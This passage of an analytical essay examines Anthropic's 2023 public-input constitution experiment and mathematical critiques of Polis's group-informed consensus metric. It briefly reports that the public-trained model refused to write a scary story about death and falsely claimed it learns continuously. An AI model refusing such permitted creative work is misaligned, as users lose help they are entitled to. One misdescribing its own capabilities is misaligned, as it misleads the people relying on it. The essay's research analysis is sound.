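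Another test, OpinionQA, measures how closely a model's answers to opinion survey questions match those of different groups of Americans. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and letting a sample of the public choose the principles did not measurably change that. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, probably under the influence of the principles on impartiality. If so, the lower scores are consistent with the participants' request for a neutral assistant, since a model that withholds its opinions will match every group less closely.

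The public model was more forthcoming on matters of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the standard model said it had no view. The public model did worse in other examples. It refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because of the principle favouring the least scary response. The participants who agreed with that statement may well have been thinking of a menacing AI, not horror fiction. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model correctly answered that it did not change with new experiences. Huang and colleagues link the public model's answer to a principle that favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement".

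Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences, so these examples are weak evidence of how often such things happen. But they do show that a statement with broad agreement can still be a poor instruction.

### No comparison with another selection rule

The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the difference in bias almost certainly comes from the change of text. Few exercises in public participation have effects that can be traced this closely. Training several models on each constitution would have been better, though, since a trivial rewording might also move the scores a little.

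It is much harder to say which feature of the text mattered. The public constitution had different authors, more principles, more positive wording and different subjects, and any of these could have reduced bias. Huang and colleagues conclude that the results validate "the capability of broad public participation" to reduce bias without sacrificing performance. That conclusion is too strong, because an Anthropic employee who added a line about disability might have reduced bias by much the same amount.

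The experiment also did not test group-informed consensus. Testing it would have required at least one more model, trained on statements chosen from the same votes by another rule, such as overall approval or the lowest approval in either group. That model would quite possibly have come out nearly the same, because every statement selected for the experiment had the support of at least 72% of both groups and so was also popular overall. Huang and colleagues published the votes, so it is easy to check how far the rankings differ, but finding out whether the difference affects a model's behaviour would take more work.

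Huang and colleagues define success as a model whose behaviour is consistent with the public's preferences, but they acknowledge that they did not measure this directly. The raters were paid workers from another platform, and the researchers did not report asking the participants whether they liked the model trained on their principles. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both constitutions. Anthropic later called this "likely a mistake" because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. The public constitution may therefore have had less effect than it could have.

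CIP called the experiment a success. It did show that a company can train a working model on statements from the public, but the training took considerable expertise. Anthropic doubted that the team could have done it without close help from the method's developers. Early versions of the model answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses, until the team reduced the weight given to harmlessness.

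### What Anthropic used afterwards

The instructions told participants that their rules would train an AI chatbot. Anthropic used the rules to train an experimental chatbot, but Claude's constitution remained the one that Anthropic's employees had written.

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one of the public's principles to the constitution of Claude 3, a released product. The principle concerns understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities, and the paper credits it with reducing stereotype bias. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023. About half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's constitution, so there was less to add than the figure of 75 suggests. Even so, one addition is very few, and Anthropic chose which one. The company didn't explain why it left out the rest, such as the principles on balanced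 information. This falls well short of the point-by-point answer that Tang had recommended to OpenAI.

The disability principle is also the best argument for asking the public. Anthropic's employees had written their document with some care but left this principle out, and adding it apparently improved the model. It is weaker evidence for the group-informed consensus score, because simply collecting suggestions might have produced the same idea.

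In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains its reasoning. Anthropic had come to believe that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways, and that a list of separate principles does not teach them this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, and expects to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. Its account of how it wrote the document does not mention a public vote.

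Polis fits the new format badly because it produces a ranking of short statements, the kind of list that Anthropic gave up. The public could still use Polis to vote on particular questions within the document, such as how to weigh a user's wishes against the interests of others. Those questions scored poorly in 2023.

Anthropic has since sought opinions in other ways. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes interviews, published in March 2026, with nearly 81,000 Claude users about what they want and fear from AI. It says the company changes Claude's behaviour and its own products in response to such research. The users came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), making the group far larger and more international than the one in 2023. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports on discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists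 from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution.

In both cases Anthropic decides how to use the input it receives. The 2023 participants had somewhat more power because a published rule turned their votes into training principles, though only for a research model. Lawfare raised the same issue about the 2026 constitution, noting that it is not yet clear whether outsiders who examine the document will have any real authority to amend it.

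## What mathematical analysis and vote data show about the metric

Anthropic never compared group-informed consensus with another way of choosing statements, but other researchers have studied the score using proofs and the votes from past conversations.

### The score depends on one division into groups

Blair and colleagues consider a conversation with groups of 70 and 30 people, in which 60 people agree with a statement. If 60% of each group agrees, the score is 0.36, leaving out the smoothing. If all 30 people in the smaller group agree but only 30 of the 70 in the larger one do, the score rises to 0.43. Here, a statement that most of the larger group does not support scores higher than one with a clear majority in both groups.

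This happens because, for a given total number of supporters, the product is highest when each group supplies the same number. Thirty supporters in each group make 900 cross-group pairs of people who agree, while 42 in one and 18 in the other make 756. Most people would not take "every group tends to agree" to mean a count of such pairs, though counting them has some merit because each pair links the two groups. The oddity matters mainly in the middle of the ranking, because a score as high as Anthropic's cut-off requires strong support in every group.

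The position of the boundary matters too. If the same 60 supporters belong to two groups of 50, with 30 in each, the score falls from 0.43 back to 0.36, although nobody has changed a vote. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) questions the steps used to draw the boundary. Filling in missing votes with averages assigns people opinions they never expressed, principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can leave somebody far from the centre of their own group. These concerns are reasonable, but Grossi does not show a case in which they changed a result.

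Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants instead of one. To score statement X, they split the participants into those who agree with another statement, Y, and those who do not, and measure X's support on each side. They repeat this for every other statement and average the results. In their smallest example, six people vote on X and Y. Four agree with X, two agree with Y, and one agrees with both. Half of Y's supporters and three quarters of the other participants therefore agree with X. The product of these two fractions is 3/8 and the minimum is 1/2.

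They develop two versions. The first, pairwise disagreement, uses the product but gives less weight to lopsided splits. It is equivalent to finding the share of statements on which each pair of X's supporters voted differently, then adding up those shares. A statement scores well if many people support it and those people have little else in common, which is close to the plain meaning of bridging. The second version applies Remesh's rule to every split, taking the lower of the two approval rates, and averages the results.

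Blair and colleagues prove that a score must be an average of this kind if it treats all participants alike, stays the same when every participant is duplicated, and gives two pooled sets of statements the weighted average of their separate scores. The last condition is the most contestable because it gives every statement equal weight in defining the divisions, so ten rewordings of one complaint count ten times. The researchers suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements, which would return some discretion to a moderator.

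The scores were tested on surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. In 2007 both alternatives to group-informed consensus ranked the centrist François Bayrou first, with 47% approval. Group-informed consensus ranked him 11th out of 12, and its first choice had fewer supporters, who were also more alike than Bayrou's. This is a bad result for group-informed consensus, but it does not seem to be typical. In 2002 it picked the same winner as one of the alternatives, and on three smaller datasets all the rankings were similar.

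The researchers then deleted votes from the election data to see whether each score could still recover its original ranking. Group-informed consensus became less reliable once more than half the votes were missing. When the deletions imitated Polis's routing and few votes remained, its rankings tended to run opposite to the original. Both alternatives stayed much more reliable. Real conversations are often missing far more than half their votes. The median Polis dataset in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, contains 15.5% of the possible votes. Anthropic's had at most about 14%, because its 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes and would have cast 275,550 if everyone had voted on all 275 accepted statements.

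This test is probably too hard on Polis. Blair and colleagues kept Polis's rule of excluding people with fewer than seven votes. With 12 candidates and 15% of votes observed, the average voter has about two votes left, and fewer than one in a thousand has at least seven. A Polis participant who votes on 15% of 200 statements has cast 30 votes. Much of the collapse may come from the exclusion rule, which leaves almost nobody to group. Candidates competing for one office are also an imperfect substitute for statements. The researchers formed the groups once at the end, whereas Polis updates them as votes arrive.

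They ran a more telling check on a real Polis conversation with 371 statements. Using Polis's own groups, their code reproduced the official scores. When they formed the groups themselves, by a method as close to Polis's as they could make it, the new ranking put roughly 89% of pairs of statements in the same order. But at least one statement's score moved by 0.565, more than half the scale. So the overall order mostly held, but a particular statement's result could depend on how the groups were formed. Statements that nearly everybody likes are the least affected, because moving people between groups changes little when both groups agree.

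### What the software and the convener contribute

The final votes do not fully determine the groups. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and matched Polis's number in only 70. The recalculation gave more groups than Polis had reported in 33 conversations and fewer in nine. Polis starts each update from the groups it already has, so the order in which votes arrived affects the final groups. The published data don't record the intermediate steps, so outsiders cannot reproduce the groups exactly.

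Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better. A grouping that changes slowly is useful while participants are looking at the map. But reporting two groups where the final votes suggest three affects the score, because two sets of people then share one near-veto. Polis also considers only groupings of two to five, never a single group, so even participants who broadly agree will normally appear as two camps.

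Routing strongly favors statements that draw agreement. If two statements separate the groups equally well and each has ten votes, one with only agree votes gets 121 times the priority of one with only disagree votes. At 30 votes the ratio is 961. Still, most statements on Polis seem to be fairly agreeable to begin with, rather than looking popular because of routing. Among statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author, 82% drew more agreement than disagreement. This share barely depends on how many votes a statement received, since it is 80% among statements with at least one such vote and 84% among those with at least fifty. Gelauff suggests testing this with data from the period of over a year when a bug made routing roughly uniform, but did not carry out the test.

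The vote data give less reason than the Uber case did to suspect conveners of planting the consensus. Conveners' seed statements are the least popular kind, whereas they should be unusually popular if conveners generally planted the consensus. About 70% of seeds won majority agreement, compared with 84% of participants' statements. Disagreements made up 29% of votes on seeds and 17% of votes on participants' statements. This fits the advice to write seeds on both sides of an issue. It does not rule out a subtler influence, since seeds also show participants what kind of statement to write.

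Moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, though the typical conversation rejected a far smaller share. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversations. The rejected statements had 9 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed on them. The difference in disagreement was not significant. One would expect this pattern if moderators removed unclear or irrelevant statements more than unwelcome ones. The comparison excludes statements that moderators rejected before anyone saw them. Rejections normally happen this way under strict moderation, which about half the conversations with a known policy used.

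Conveners also have considerable control over how many votes are missing. In 48 conversations, they admitted few enough statements for participants to get through, and the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements. In 64 open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on 15%. People given the shorter lists cast slightly more votes in the same time (33 against 27), although Gelauff cannot say that the shorter list was the reason. A convener worried about unstable groups could therefore keep the list short, but participants would then see fewer of each other's ideas.

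### Agreement and representation

A list of statements can score well and still include nothing that many people agree with. Suppose three of six participants are red and three are blue, and the convener will choose the three highest-scoring statements. One red and one blue participant support the same three moderate statements. The other two reds agree only with a statement that nobody else supports, and the other two blues agree only with a different statement that nobody else supports. Group-informed consensus gives each moderate statement 0.16 and each partisan one 0.12. The convener therefore chooses the three moderate statements, and four of the six participants agree with none of them.

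*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce justified representation, a fairness condition from the theory of committee elections. Suppose a convener chooses k statements. For any group that makes up at least 1/k of the participants and agrees on some statement, at least one member must agree with at least one chosen statement. With six people and three statements to choose, a group needs only two people, so the two reds qualify, as do the two blues, and the list above fails. Choosing one moderate, one red and one blue statement would satisfy the condition and give everyone at least one statement they agree with.

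*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) applies the condition to Polis. It points out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, only the first set appears on the list of most-supported statements. The list it criticizes ranks statements by overall support, not by group-informed consensus. If the groups followed that divide, group-informed consensus would give both sets a low score, so both sides would lose their statements.

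Selecting statements fairly is hard when each person votes on only a few of them. Imagine that half the participants agree only with statement A, the other half agree only with B and C, and the convener wants two statements. All three have 50% support, but the list has to include A, because B and C would leave half the participants with nothing. To see this, the convener needs to know that the same people support B and C, which vote totals don't show. Only people who voted on at least two of the three statements can supply that information. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a platform decides in advance who sees which statements, the number of voters it needs can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would then require about 2,000 times as many voters. If the platform instead chooses what to show based on earlier votes, the number of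 voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

In their test on 13 Polis datasets, choosing the most-supported statements failed a check for a stronger form of justified representation in 38% of cases. An adaptive method that saw only 20 votes per person passed in 83%. A list that fails the check can still provide this form of representation, because passing is sufficient but not necessary. Before the test, the researchers used predictions to fill in missing votes and removed every statement with more than 60% approval, because popular statements made the problem trivial.

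Group-informed consensus is designed to find widely popular statements. If a convener chooses ten statements, a single one with more than 90% agreement is enough to satisfy justified representation, because the remaining participants make up less than a tenth of the total. Anthropic's list very probably passed because its statements had such broad support, yet it left out the controversial seed statements. Justified representation prevents a large group with something in common from being shut out completely, but it does not ensure that the list includes what that group cares about most.

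Adding the condition seems to reduce the score only slightly. If opinion falls into two groups, and each group has a statement that all its members support, a convener choosing eight statements can include one for each group and choose the other six by score. This keeps at least three quarters of the best possible total. Revel and colleagues found a smaller loss when they chose eight comments for each of ten questions from two Remesh sessions on campus protests. Ranking comments by their lowest approval rate among left, centre and right satisfied the condition for only half the questions and left 15% of participants with no selected comment they agreed with. Enforcing the condition cut that share to 4% and reduced the score by about 6%. They tested Remesh's rule with predefined groups and relied on predicted votes, so the numbers may not apply to Polis.

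Polis partly addresses this by also picking out statements that distinguish each opinion group. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it comes with no guarantee. It also doesn't help if the convener uses only the consensus ranking, as Anthropic did. A 2024 randomised trial by Venkat suggests that participants notice the difference. According to Gelauff, Venkat showed a nationally representative sample summaries made by Polis, a method from social choice theory and a method that analyses arguments. People felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by the Polis one. The trial compared whole summaries, so it does not show how much of the difference came from the score.

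### Vague statements and hidden conflict

OpenAI's Arka Dhar had already complained to Tang that generic statements win agreement more easily than detailed ones. Revel and colleagues similarly worry that rewarding approval from different groups may favour moderate comments over legitimate ideological ones. They imagine a forum for fans of rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts both sides like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both. Ranking posts by a bridging score would fill the page with posts about Allen, although most fans came to discuss other things.

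Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, two of the main advocates of bridging, would compare this with what platforms do now. They want ranking systems to counter destructive divisiveness. In Revel and colleagues' summary of their case, comments approved by diverse groups tend to be less toxic, more informative and of higher quality than comments chosen for engagement alone. This is a good argument for bridging on social media, where the alternative is a divisive feed, but a weaker one for a consultation on rules, where the convener could choose statements differently and may need an answer on the points that divide people.

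*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* tested the claim about vagueness by measuring how much raters disagree about whether a policy permits or prohibits concrete cases. A case scores 0 if all raters give the same clear answer and 1 if they split evenly, and the policy's ambiguity score is the average over all cases. To do this at scale, the researchers used language models to generate the cases and simulate the raters, typically 30 with different backgrounds.

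The researchers applied the measure to Taiwan's Uber conversation and to three conversations from Austria's citizens' assembly on climate policy. They expected ambiguous statements to win more support across the two opinion groups, because vague wording postpones disagreement. They found no stable positive link between ambiguity and cross-group support in any of the four conversations. They measured bridging by Remesh's rule, but report similar results with the product.

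A second dataset, from a British experiment in which small groups rated AI-written compromise statements on a seven-point scale, suggests why. As the statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more chose "slightly agree" or a neutral answer, while the amount of disagreement changed only modestly. Vague wording seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without persuading opponents. Polis would miss part of this loss of enthusiasm because it counts slight agreement the same as strong agreement.

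These results count against the strong claim that vagueness reliably produces a high score, but they do not fully answer the objection. The simulated raters' scores correlated at only 0.48 with human raters' scores in a single test on 20 university speech policies, and nobody checked them against humans on the Polis statements. A measure that noisy could easily hide a modest link between vagueness and score. The analysis also did not account for possible distortions from statement length and machine translation. It looked at the general trend across statements, whereas a convener mostly uses the top of the list, where a few platitudes could do well without affecting the trend much.

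An example from Blair and colleagues shows that the choice of score may matter. In a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, group-informed consensus gave the top rank to a fairly specific worry that customers would face higher prices and go out less. Pairwise disagreement gave a higher rank to the much vaguer statement that something had to be done about income inequality and that the policy was a good if imperfect start.

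The complaint about hidden conflict is harder to answer, because a clear statement can still avoid the main dispute. The points of consensus did this on caning in Taiwan and on individual liberty in Anthropic's experiment. A convener who wants the dispute on the agenda can find the most divisive statements in the same votes, as the organisers of Taiwan's 2024 workshop did, but has to choose to look for them.
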